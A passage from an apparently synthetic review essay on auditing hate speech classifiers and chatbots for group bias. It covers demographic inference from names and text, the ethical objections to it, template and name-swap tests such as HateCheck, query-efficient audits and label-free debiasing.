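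Dasanaike is more favourable to language models, whose best result on balanced samples from Florida and North Carolina was 84.7%, against 68.2% for BISG. Dasanaike adds that the models can work outside the United States, where BISG's census tables don't apply. An auditor can also combine the two methods. When Pipal and colleagues used a language model's answer to update the BISG probabilities, accuracy rose by 3.9 to 5.4 points.

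An audit compares groups, so it can be accurate even when many individual labels are wrong. In the North Carolina sample, the share of registered Democrats was 52.9 points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Assigning each voter their most probable race understated this gap by 36% to 65%, depending on the tool. BIRDiE, a statistical method that keeps the probabilities and estimates race and the outcome jointly, estimated the gap at 54.1 points using only surnames and counties. Its estimates varied with the settings, and one version that used only surnames was off by 12 points.

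BIRDiE relies on the assumption that the outcome doesn't depend on a person's name once their race and location are known. This could be reasonable when auditing a text classifier that never sees the author's name, but not if the race probabilities came from the dialect model, because the classifier reads the same words as that model.

### Language models that read a person's writing

A large language model can also infer attributes from clues other than dialect. In one example, GPT-4 infers that a commuter lives in Melbourne from their online complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre drivers use there.

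In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) studied the inference of personal attributes from text as a threat to privacy. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and tested nine language models on eight attributes. GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three was correct for 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worse on age (78.3%) and income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time. Removing names, places, dates and similar details from the comments still left accuracy on location at about 55%, down from 86%, so anonymising a corpus may not prevent this kind of inference.

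These results are less encouraging for an auditor than they look. The eight attributes don't include race or religion. The researchers didn't ask users for the correct answers, but read each profile and recorded what they could work out, sometimes with a search engine. They chose comments from forums likely to contain personal information, and still found only 1,184 of a possible 4,160 labels. The scores exclude the least certain of those labels. The 85.5% therefore measures agreement with careful human readers about people who had revealed something about themselves.

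Accuracy is much lower on ordinary posts by people who have stated their own demographics. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three language models could infer an author's demographics from the text of a post, using 10,000 tweets by 1,000 survey respondents. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini declined to answer for 76% to 99% of posts, depending on the attribute, so only Claude gave enough answers to assess.

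Claude was correct about race 79% of the time, but 79% of the respondents were white, so always guessing "white" would have done as well. It recognised 96% of the white respondents, 17% of the Black respondents and 22% of the Hispanic respondents. In a sample of 1,000 with the same make-up, it would recognise about 15 of the 86 Black respondents. It was correct about gender 69% of the time, compared with 54% for always guessing "female". It did slightly better than always guessing the most common answer on political ideology, and no better on the other six attributes.

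The amount of text probably explains part of the difference between the two studies. The Reddit profiles had 11 comments on average, while the tweets averaged 92 characters. A hate speech corpus with one short post per author is closer to the tweet data.

Some researchers try to reduce errors by requiring two models to agree. *Polarization by Default* (2026), an audit of how language models select social media posts, gave two small models each author's profile description and up to 20 posts. It recorded a label only if both models gave the same answer. They agreed 79% of the time with the profile descriptions and 70% without them. Without them, the models could determine minority status for only about 30% of authors, too few for the analysis. The audit covered only Twitter because the other two platforms in the study, Bluesky and Reddit, didn't provide comparable descriptions.

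*Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also used agreement between models, but gave them the names of people who wrote or said particular quotations. A manual check of 200 people, whose labels came partly from the models and partly from the Wikidata database, found errors in the labels of two. Models may already have information about people with Wikidata entries, so this low error rate is a poor guide to the models' accuracy on unknown Twitter users.

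Agreement is also weak evidence if both models rely on the same stereotypes, and there is reason to suspect they do. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) generated 14,000 artificial conversations between a simulated user and one of three small open models. In some, the user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits stereotypically linked to a particular group. The researchers then used *linear probes*, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors, to find out which group the model had assigned to the user.

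After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Google's Gemma 2 indicated an Asian user 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Meta's Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When users had stated their gender and then discussed interests associated with a different gender, the probe for Llama still gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. The models almost never mentioned these assumptions when the user asked directly, so an auditor could not reliably detect them by asking the model.

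No real people took part, so the experiment doesn't measure how often such guesses are wrong, but it does show what they can be based on. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports similar trouble with age, in newer models and on real writing. It tested six frontier models on three texts whose style didn't match the writers' recorded ages, and describes misjudged ages and poorly calibrated confidence. Three texts are too few to estimate an error rate, but the design separates age from style, which ordinary test data can't do because older people often do write more formally.

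Stereotyped labels are a particular problem when the system under audit also works from text. Pagan and colleagues warn that inference can become circular, because the associations used to guess an author's identity may also drive the system's decisions. Suppose a language model labels men who write about clothing design as female, and the classifier under audit wrongly flags many posts on that subject. The audit would find a higher false positive rate for "women", even if the classifier treated men and women who write about clothing design the same.

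## The case against assigning people to groups by inference

Some researchers object to inferred labels however accurate they are. The firmest objection is in *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024), which reviews how language researchers use names to study gender and race, and concludes that inferring a person's identity from a name is "simply unacceptable". The researchers argue that the practice most misrepresents people who are already marginalized, and that pursuing fairness does not justify this harm, so their objection also covers audits. Three of the four authors are trans and expect name-based tools to fail on their own names.

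Other critics take a more moderate position. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, advises researchers to avoid using gender unless their question requires it. When a reviewer said this might discourage checks for algorithmic bias, Larson replied that such checks are consistent with the guidelines and make gender a necessary category. Larson says researchers should then define what they mean by gender and explain how they assigned it. An audit with inferred labels could meet both requirements, though Larson calls self-identification the "gold standard".

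### Overriding self-identification

Larson draws on the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of research ethics, which requires researchers to give weight to people's own opinions and choices. An auditor who guesses an author's gender replaces the author's own answer with a guess. The nonprofit Partnership on AI (2025) holds in its guidelines on demographic data that people have a right to choose whether, when and for what purposes they appear in a dataset, and inference removes even the choice to stay out. Some people deliberately avoid signalling their gender. Gautam and colleagues cite a study in which half of the gender-nonconforming respondents who changed their name picked a gender-neutral one.

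Hamidi, Scheuerman and Branham (2018), in *Gender Recognition or Gender Reductionism?*, asked 13 transgender people, three of them technologists, about software that recognises gender from faces, bodies or voices. All 13 had serious concerns, and none could think of a benefit to users. Seven thought being misgendered by a machine would be worse than by a person, some of them because computers seem more objective. Three thought it would be better, and one of these said they would just conclude that "this machine is stupid". The other three expected it to feel the same.

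These interviews are weaker evidence about audits because the researchers described uses in marketing, security and robotics, where a system may act on its guess in front of the person. In an audit, the guess is stored in a table that the person who wrote the text never sees. Hamidi and colleagues also write that they are not necessarily arguing for eliminating gender recognition.

Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, argue that inferred labels can harm even people who are unaware of them, because the labels continue a long history of authorities classifying populations in order to control them. But people don't agree to have a classifier judge their posts either, and an audit may be the only way to learn that the classifier removes more posts by people like them.

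The argument from self-identification gives auditors a strong reason to ask people how they identify whenever they can. It is harder to apply to an old corpus whose authors nobody can reach. In *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018) prefer self-identification on ethical grounds but call inference "unavoidable" in large historical studies. Inference is unavoidable only if the study has to happen, and Gautam and colleagues remind researchers that they can refuse to do it.

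### People the categories leave out

Most name-based tools sort people into men and women. *Edge interventions can mitigate demographic and prestige disparities in the Computer Science coauthorship network* (2025) used four of them and acknowledges that none could label a non-binary academic correctly. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) covers 304 papers and found that most of them also distinguish only two genders.

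A tool that infers only two genders misclassifies every non-binary person, but its overall accuracy can still be high. The 139 non-binary scholars in Lockhart and colleagues' survey made up 0.7% of the sample, so a two-category tool that was right about everyone else would be 99.3% accurate.

Tools that infer race also leave people out. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* (Kozlowski et al., 2022) excluded Native Americans and people of two or more races because names gave too little information about them. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, 2,000 North Carolina voters reported a category that the tools could not return, such as American Indian or multiracial. The tools' accuracy figures cover only the other 17,998 voters.

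Auditors can't find a problem that affects a group their categories leave out. Tomasev, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics*, cite a toxicity detector that routinely rated drag queens as offensive as white supremacists. An audit by inferred gender would have counted the drag queens as men or women, depending on their names, and might have missed this problem.

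The small number of non-binary authors is a poor reason to leave them out. With one harmless post from each of 139 non-binary authors, an auditor could estimate a false positive rate of 20% to within about 7 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a large gap between groups.

Inferring gender from names leaves out non-binary people, but so does a questionnaire with only two gender options, so the objection is partly to the categories themselves. A questionnaire can add options, though, while no list of names can identify who is non-binary. Tomasev and colleagues go further and suggest that sexual orientation and gender identity may be "fundamentally unmeasurable", because they can change over time and between social settings. Taken strictly, that would also rule out asking people directly, though an answer at least records how a person described themselves on a particular day.

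### Who bears the errors

Lockhart and colleagues provide the best evidence on this point because they asked people directly about their gender and race. They emailed 139,882 addresses of authors who published in sociology, economics or communication journals between 2016 and 2020, and 14% took part. They then ran the respondents' names through four gender tools and four race tools and compared the results with the respondents' answers. For race, they counted even a partial match as correct. The table gives results for the most popular gender tool, Genderize.io, and the most accurate race tool, predictrace.

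| Attribute inferred | Group | Share labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Everyone | 4.6% |
| Gender | Chinese men | 13% |
| Gender | Chinese women | 43% |
| Gender | Transgender people | 57% |
| Gender | Non-binary people | 100% |
| Race | Everyone | 14% |
| Race | White, Chinese, Korean and Vietnamese people | Under 10% |
| Race | Black, Filipino, Middle Eastern and North African people | 55% to 80% |

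Genderize.io also misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men.

The errors affect some minorities more than others. The race tool worked well for Chinese scholars, and the gender tool misgendered Hispanic scholars less often than most other groups, because Spanish names tend to signal gender clearly. Errors are common where names carry little information about race or gender. Two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, can both become "Zhang Wei" in Latin letters, and more training data can't restore the difference. Black and white Americans also share many names, a legacy of slavery. Among transgender people, 92% of those misgendered were also non-binary, so most of these errors come from the lack of a non-binary category rather than from ambiguous names.

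Leaving uncertain cases unlabelled can also exclude some groups more than others. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* (2026) found that confidence thresholds disproportionately exclude people from Asian countries. In Pipal and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. Partly for this reason, its labels overstated the 4.3-year age gap between white and Black voters by 6.0 years.

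Lockhart and colleagues surveyed scholars who publish in English, so the overall error rates won't apply to users of a social network. The researchers expect the rates for particular groups, such as Chinese women, to be more stable. Claude's guesses about the race of people who wrote tweets showed that inference from text can be just as uneven.

Unlike the argument from self-identification, this objection would lose its force if a tool made few errors and spread them evenly. Where the errors are concentrated, the people the tool mislabels may also be harmed by the classifier being audited, because the audit is least able to detect unfairness to them.

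### Reusing an audit's tools and tables

Gautam and colleagues give an example from their own field. In 2012 Vogel and Jurafsky studied gender disparities in academic publishing and released a list of language researchers with a binary gender label for each. Others were still using the labels years later. The list misgenders some trans scientists and gives their former names, and some of those affected have spoken publicly about the harm. Vogel and Jurafsky had a benign purpose, but they could not control how others used the list once it was public.

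The possible harms are greater for sexual orientation. Tomasev and colleagues note that authorities in some countries that criminalise homosexuality already use social media and dating apps to find queer people. A model that predicts orientation could help them search on a much larger scale. The campaign group Access Now, in *What is automated recognition of gender and sexual orientation?*, gives a similar warning about tools that use names, faces or voices.

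Even a tool meant to improve fairness can expose people. Tomasev and colleagues describe models that identify LGBTQ+ patients from clinical notes so that hospitals can assess the quality of their care. The models could also identify patients who have not told their doctors that they are LGBTQ+.

An audit adds more to these dangers when it creates a tool or dataset that doesn't already exist. Refusing to build a tool that guesses gender from first names prevents little, since anyone can already use Genderize.io. A table that links accounts to inferred religion or sexual orientation may exist nowhere else, and a wrong entry can endanger someone as much as a correct one. A table of self-reported labels could also leak, but people who would be in danger can decline to answer. The case against inferring labels is therefore strongest for attributes that people have reason to hide.

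### How far safeguards answer the objections

Many researchers who infer demographic labels publish only group totals. For example, *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* (2026) uses names to describe whole research communities, while accepting that names don't reveal anyone's self-identified gender or ethnicity. Publishing only totals largely prevents outsiders from reusing the labels, provided the groups are big enough. Mohammad (2020), in *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research*, warns that some gender groups may be too small for anonymity even in aggregate. The organisation that inferred the labels still has a table of individuals, made without asking them, and the totals include the inference tool's errors and omit the people it has no category for.

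Adding noise to the totals, as in differential privacy, protects small groups better but does not address the other objections. *Eyes Off My Data* reports that participants in a discussion organised by Partnership on AI judged a version of this technique not entirely sufficient to protect against the harms of collecting demographic data.

Kozlowski and colleagues split each author between racial groups by probability, for example 0.60 white, 0.35 Black and 0.05 other, and add up the fractions. They say the method can't be used to identify an individual author's race. This partly answers the objection about self-identification, because the researchers never assert that a particular person is Black. But a probability of 0.98 is close to a label, and anyone with the table can turn the probabilities into labels by choosing the largest one for each author. The method also doesn't help the groups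 it excludes, and it can be less accurate than hard labels, which assign each person to one group. In Pipal and colleagues' sample, weighting voters by probability understated the gap in Democratic registration between Black and white voters by 58% to 81%, compared with 36% to 65% for hard labels.

Article 4a of the EU's AI Act already requires auditors who rely on that article to delete the labels. Deletion removes most of the danger posed by the table of labels if nobody has copied it, though the inference tool may survive. It comes too late to answer the objection that the auditor should never have assigned the labels, and it doesn't fix errors or missing categories.

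Validating inferred labels against self-reports is the only safeguard that directly addresses unequal errors. Gautam and colleagues write that nobody should take results seriously without it, and that a validation study of one population can't simply be applied to another. Lockhart and colleagues recommend surveying part of the population under study to learn how far off the estimates are and in which direction.

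Even then, correcting for a group's average error may not be enough. In their survey, Black scholars with a parent who had a PhD were more likely to be labelled correctly than those whose parents had not attended college, while the pattern was reversed among Indian scholars. If a classifier also treats people differently by social class, a single correction for all Black authors will give the wrong answer.

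Validating a tool against a survey can show how many non-binary people it mislabels, but can't make it recognise them. People outside the survey still have labels they didn't choose. If the auditor can survey enough people to measure the tool's errors in every group, those people may be enough for an audit without inference.

### Labelling individuals and estimating group rates

An auditor can sometimes use a proxy to look for a disparity without recording anyone's group. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American advocacy organisation, distinguishes this use of proxies from inferring individual traits. For example, an auditor could compare a classifier's false positive rates on harmless posts with and without the habitual "be" of African American English. The result would describe how the classifier treats a way of writing, without creating a table of users' races that could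 leak.

The objections about self-identification and reuse are therefore much weaker. The other two apply again if the auditor presents the result as a rate for Black users, because the comparison leaves out Black people who don't write this way and includes people from other groups who do. Tomasev and colleagues accept proxies where the data provide enough context, but warn that the definition of a proxy group can contain harmful stereotypes.

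Gautam and colleagues object to many group estimates as well. They argue that counting papers by people named Madeleine and Marius can't give trustworthy information about gender in a field unless someone asks those people their gender. Their objection is mainly to weak evidence, so a good validation survey could answer it. Lockhart and colleagues accept aggregate estimates with roughly that kind of validation. They also accept inference in studies of how people are perceived, which could include a test of whether human moderators are harsher on usernames that readers associate with Black people.

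Gautam and colleagues do not object to studying what a language model associates with a name, and they find it "marginally acceptable" to use imaginary people to study bias. An auditor can similarly test a classifier by changing a name or a group term in a text and checking whether the classification changes, without deciding which group any real author belongs to.

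## The case for testing altered texts instead of grouping people

Suppose an auditor runs "My neighbour is Muslim" and "My neighbour is Christian" through a hate speech classifier. If the first sentence gets a higher score, the change of religion caused the difference, because the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The auditor can invent such sentences, so the test needs no personal data.

A related method labels real texts by the groups they mention. Both methods rely on target attributes (whom a text is about), so they show how a system treats texts about Muslims, for example, which may differ from how it treats texts by Muslims.

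### Identity terms in templates

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) proposed the method for the common case where the writers' demographics are unknown. The researchers worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools. Their classifier, trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic training comments but in 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

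To measure the problem, the researchers wrote sentences with a gap, such as "I hate all ___" and "___ people are just like everyone else", and filled the gap with each of about 50 identity terms. This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. They calculated the false positive rate for each term and added up the differences from the overall rate. Huang and colleagues later used the same sum for groups of authors.

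They then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the terms most overrepresented in toxic training comments, and retrained the classifier. The sum fell by 29%, and overall performance barely changed. When they added 4,620 random passages instead, the sum rose by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of passages.

Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. Suppose a classifier gives a high score to every comment containing "gay". A website that deletes high-scoring comments would silence people who use the word, while one that sends those comments to its moderators first might publish them sooner than others. The test result would be the same for both websites.

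### Real comments labelled by the group they mention

Templates cover only the phrases and terms that someone thought to include. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) therefore released a set of 1.8 million real comments with toxicity ratings, now known as Civil Comments. For 450,000 of them, crowdworkers also answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" A person can recognise "same-sex marriage" as a reference to gay people, but a search for identity terms could miss it.

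The groups differ in how much abuse they attract. About 28% of the comments that mention gay people are toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Borkan and colleagues wanted measures that this imbalance wouldn't distort and didn't depend on a single score cut-off. They used the *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment gets a lower score than a randomly chosen toxic one. The AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

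They calculated it on three selections of comments for each group:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares harmless and toxic comments that both mention the group.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value warns of false positives for the group.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value warns of missed abuse.

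Suppose a classifier gives these scores to eight comments.

| Comments | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group | 0.3, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.9 |
| Don't mention the group | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.7 |

The subgroup AUC is 1, because both harmless comments about the group score below both toxic comments about it. The BNSP AUC is also 1. But the harmless comment about the group at 0.6 scores above the toxic comment at 0.5, which doesn't mention the group, so one of the four BPSN pairs is in the wrong order and the BPSN AUC is 0.75. Any cut-off low enough to catch all the toxic comments will also flag a harmless comment about the group.

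Borkan and colleagues compared an early and a later version of Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity classifier. On template sentences, the BPSN AUC for "homosexual" rose from 0.43 to 0.91 and for "gay" from 0.57 to 0.84. Tests on real comments found more bias than the template tests, although the worst-affected groups were much the same. The later version improved on short comments but much less on the full set. Its developers had added mostly short comments as harmless training examples, and none for some groups, such as Black and Asian people, whose results didn't improve. A developer can therefore fix most of the bias that a template test detects and still leave much of the bias on real comments.

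### HateCheck

*HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) broadened the test from single words to kinds of statement. The researchers reviewed earlier work and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate, then designed a test for each of 29 abilities that a hate speech classifier should have. Eighteen of the tests contain hateful statements, such as threats or misspelled insults, and the other 11 contain harmless statements that resemble them.

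Most cases come from templates that cover seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every case, and the researchers dropped any template that produced a disputed case. The final set has 3,728 cases, 2,563 of them hateful.

The first systems they tested included Perspective and a BERT model trained on an older hate speech dataset. Both did badly on harmless statements.

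| Test | Correct answer | BERT accuracy | Perspective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threats against a group | Hateful | 87.2% | 100% |
| Positive statements about a group | Harmless | 21.7% | 54.0% |
| Slurs reclaimed by members of the group | Harmless | 39.5% | 28.4% |
| Posts that quote hate to condemn it | Harmless | 26.6% | 15.6% |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | Harmless | 12.8% | 3.8% |

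The researchers also compared accuracy on 421 sentences that were identical except for the group mentioned. BERT classified 35% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. Perspective's accuracy was nearly equal across all seven groups, between 79.6% and 80.8%, but it got nearly every negated statement wrong.

HateCheck covers only English, but other teams have extended the approach. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), for example, provides similar tests for languages of Southeast Asia.

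### How newer systems perform

Some newer systems have largely solved HateCheck. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, ran it on three widely used systems in April and May 2025. These are the results when each system checked only for hate speech.

| System | Harmless cases flagged (of 1,165) | Hateful cases missed (of 2,563) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 23 | 0 |
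| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 31 | 494 |
| Perspective | 249 | 482 |

The study comes from a company promoting its own moderation system, and one of its authors helped create HateCheck. But the company's system came second to OpenAI's, so commercial interest probably doesn't explain OpenAI's score. A more serious concern is that HateCheck's cases are public, so developers could have trained on them.

Willats and colleagues also put three new groups into the templates: Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of human-like animal characters). The F1 score, which combines missed hate and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect system, fell from 0.996 to 0.923 for OpenAI's service, from 0.887 to 0.420 for Llama Guard and from 0.851 to 0.143 for Perspective. Part of the drop reflects policy, since many definitions of hate speech don't protect voters or furries.

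Broader tests give worse results. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries, based on four datasets, to five commercial moderation services and found that the services often relied on group terms such as "black" to predict hate. All five missed hate expressed in coded language, and they flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies to hate speech, and posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did only slightly better than the others. A near-perfect HateCheck score is therefore weak evidence of how well a system handles real posts. Röttger and colleagues had warned that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness.

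Differences between target groups also persist. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on 7,838 texts that language models had written about 34 groups. It caught 85% of the hateful texts about religion but 73% of those about sexuality. Its F1 was lowest for texts about straight people (63.5%) and also low for texts about men (73.8%), so the gaps don't all disadvantage minorities. Its overall F1 was about 85% on the machine-written texts but only 55.5% on the real posts in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

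### Swapping the user's name

Chatbots sometimes have access to a user's name, so an auditor can change who the user appears to be without changing the message. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) did this at OpenAI with six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. They took the first messages of about 1.1 million real chats and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. They used 350 names associated with two genders and four racial groups, and sorted the messages into 66 common tasks.

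A chatbot gives varying answers even to the same person, so a single pair of answers proves little. Suppose a model suggests an engineering project half the time and a teaching project half the time, regardless of the name. In a quarter of random pairs, the man will get engineering and the woman teaching, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter it will be the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted the second rate from the first:

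$$H(A, B) = E\,[\,h_F(x) - h_R(x)\,]$$

Here $x$ is a user's message, $h_F$ is the probability that a pair of answers fits a harmful stereotype about groups $A$ and $B$, and $h_R$ is the probability that it fits the reverse. In the example, $H$ is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

For gender, the net rate was below 0.1% for every model on a random sample of chats. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate exceeded 2%. The newer models' rates stayed below 1% on every task. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. They also tested four models before the final stage of training, reinforcement learning, and found rates roughly 3 to 12 times higher.

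GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, judged the pairs. Its ratings correlated well with human ratings for gender (0.86), less well for comparisons of Black and white names (0.67), and poorly for Hispanic and white names (0.34). The low rates are therefore better evidence about gender than about race.

### Audits that use fewer queries

Outside auditors can often do no more than send texts to a system and read its answers. Each query costs money, and the audit has to start again when the system changes. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, introduced a method called BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor) to reduce the number of queries. It estimates the difference between two groups' AUCs from a pool of test texts:

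1. The auditor queries the system on a small sample from the pool.
2. The auditor trains two small BERT models to imitate the system. Both must closely match the scores seen so far. Within that limit, one makes the gap between the groups as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two results.
3. The auditor queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, since those answers should narrow the range fastest.
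4. The auditor repeats steps 2 and 3 until the range is narrow enough, and reports its midpoint.

After 50 queries, for example, the range might be 0.02 to 0.20. If it later narrows to between 0.12 and 0.16, the auditor can report a gap of 0.14, give or take 0.02.

The researchers tested BAFA on a hate speech classifier they had deliberately biased, using Civil Comments, and on GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted occupations from Bias in Bios. The table gives the average number of queries needed to bring the error below a target. The alternative to BAFA is stratified sampling, which draws texts at random from each group.

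| System | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hate speech classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Biased hate speech classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries, 41-fold, is uncertain because the 95% interval for stratified sampling in that row runs from 1,268 to 7,652 queries. The reduction is also smaller for the more realistic system, GPT-4.1-mini. Its true gaps were only about 0.02 to 0.045, so an auditor who guessed zero without sending a query would already meet the 0.05 target.

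The researchers could measure the error because they knew the true gap. A real auditor would not know it and would have to rely on the range, which contained the true gap more than 95% of the time for the hate speech classifier but less often for GPT-4.1-mini. Training the imitation models also takes a lot of computing power.

BAFA reduces the number of queries an audit needs, but every text in the pool must still be labeled with a correct answer and a group. Civil Comments labels the groups that comments mention, so an auditor would still need author labels to compare authors.

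Several auditors can also share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which each auditor queries the system with private texts and sends the others only four counts, the number of texts about each of two groups and the number the system flagged in each. Adding up these counts gives the same flagging gap as pooling the texts. In one example using Civil Comments, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a gap of 23 points between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims. This gap is a difference in demographic parity, so it could partly reflect a difference in the share of comments about each group that were actually toxic.

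Auditors who share only counts can easily cheat. Among 20 honest auditors, two more who invented their counts could make the model appear fair. Biswas and colleagues therefore collect reports in rounds and give less weight to auditors whose numbers are inconsistent over time. This cut the error by up to 78% on average.

### What else changes in a swap

Template sentences are short and simple, with HateCheck's cases averaging nine words. *Audit Me If You Can* argues that such tests are a poor guide to how systems behave in real use. Annotators found almost none of HateCheck's sentences unrealistic, so the problem is mainly that real posts are more varied.

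Templates also cover only the groups that someone has listed. Röttger and colleagues include age in their definition of hate speech, but HateCheck doesn't test it. Real data can't easily fill this gap, because few of the datasets that Yu and colleagues reviewed cover age either. A Black woman whom Röttger and colleagues interviewed described abuse that was both racist and sexist, which a test of one group at a time would miss.

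Some swaps change the meaning of a sentence as well as the group it mentions. "White lives matter" is a response to "Black lives matter" and carries a different message, so a classifier that scores the two differently isn't necessarily biased. The auditor has to check that the correct answer stays the same after the swap.

Names are harder to interpret than group terms. Eloundou and colleagues cite evidence that language models associate names with gender, race, religion and age, to varying extents. If a chatbot answers Lakisha and Emily differently, it may be responding to the race, age or social class it associates with each name. Using many names reduces the influence of any single one, but doesn't remove an association that most names in a group share. Eloundou and colleagues controlled for gender by comparing Black women's names with white women's, and Black men's with white men's.

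### Texts about a group and texts by its members

Even a perfect swap can't show whether a classifier flags Black authors' posts more often than white authors' posts. A classifier could give "My Black neighbour is getting married" and "My white neighbour is getting married" the same score, and do so for every such pair, but still flag harmless posts in African American English, most of which never mention race. If dialect caused the whole 10-point gap in the earlier example, a swap test would show no bias.

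Differences in topic can have the same effect. In 2020, Perspective was about equally accurate on HateCheck's seven groups, but it flagged 84% of the posts that quoted hate to condemn it. If Black users write more such posts than white users, the system will remove more of their harmless posts, even though changing the group mentioned in each post would make little difference. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their study, because changing a name doesn't change the message, and people in different groups write differently and about different things.

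A failed swap test doesn't establish a gap between groups of authors. A classifier that penalises the word "Muslim" affects everyone who uses the word, including Christians who write about Islam. How much more it affects Muslims depends on how much more often they use it, which the test doesn't measure.

An auditor can extend the method by rewriting posts in another dialect. This would detect a bias that swapping group terms misses, but a rewrite changes several words at once and may change the tone. Testing rewritten posts also doesn't measure how often real users write that way.

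Defenders of these tests can reply that an author-level audit might find a gap of 10 points without showing whether dialect, topic or the annotators' mistakes caused it. A swap isolates one cause, so developers know what to fix. Dixon and colleagues' test, for example, showed which identity terms led the classifier to flag harmless sentences most often.

The tests are also easy to repeat. Röttger et al. and Willats et al. both ran HateCheck on Perspective's "identity attack" score with the same cut-off. Between December 2020 and spring 2025, the share of harmless cases that Perspective flagged fell from 52% to 21%, while the share of hateful cases it missed rose from 10.5% to 19%. This comparison would be hard to make in an audit of real users, because the users and their posts would have changed too.

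Finally, an invented sentence has no real author, so testing it can't leak an author's religion or mislabel an author's gender. Article 4a of the EU's AI Act also requires organisations to consider synthetic data before they process sensitive data about real people. The privacy advantage is smaller when the test uses real texts. OpenAI's study needed no demographic labels, but it needed more than a million users' messages, from which the researchers first removed personal details.

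## The case for training without group labels

A swap test can show developers that their classifier penalises the word "Muslim", but most methods for repairing the classifier need a group label for every training text. *Label-free debiasing* uses no group labels in training. It assumes that developers can find the people a classifier fails in another way, either because the classifier makes more mistakes on their texts or because their names, wording and self-descriptions indirectly indicate their group.

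If training without group labels works, developers can reduce a gap between groups without asking or guessing anyone's race, and without keeping a table of sensitive attributes that might leak. The same training run could help groups that nobody thought to list. The method could also weaken the legal argument for collecting labels, since an organisation that relies on Article 4a of the EU's AI Act must explain why other data would not correct the bias effectively.

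### Training for the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, so a group that writes 5% of the texts has little influence on the result. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) argues that the problem can grow over time. People whom a system serves badly stop using it, so the next training set contains fewer of their texts and the next version serves them even worse. In one simulation, a classifier started out about equally accurate for two groups of the same size. After 500 rounds of retraining, one group had almost vanished from the data.

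Their remedy is *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO). The developer considers every way of reweighting the training data, up to a certain distance from the original mix, and minimises the loss on the worst of them. One possible reweighting consists mostly of texts from the group that the model handles worst, so the developer can guard against it without knowing which texts those are. In practice this means minimising

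$$C\,\sqrt{E\big[\max(\ell - \eta,\,0)^2\big]} + \eta,$$

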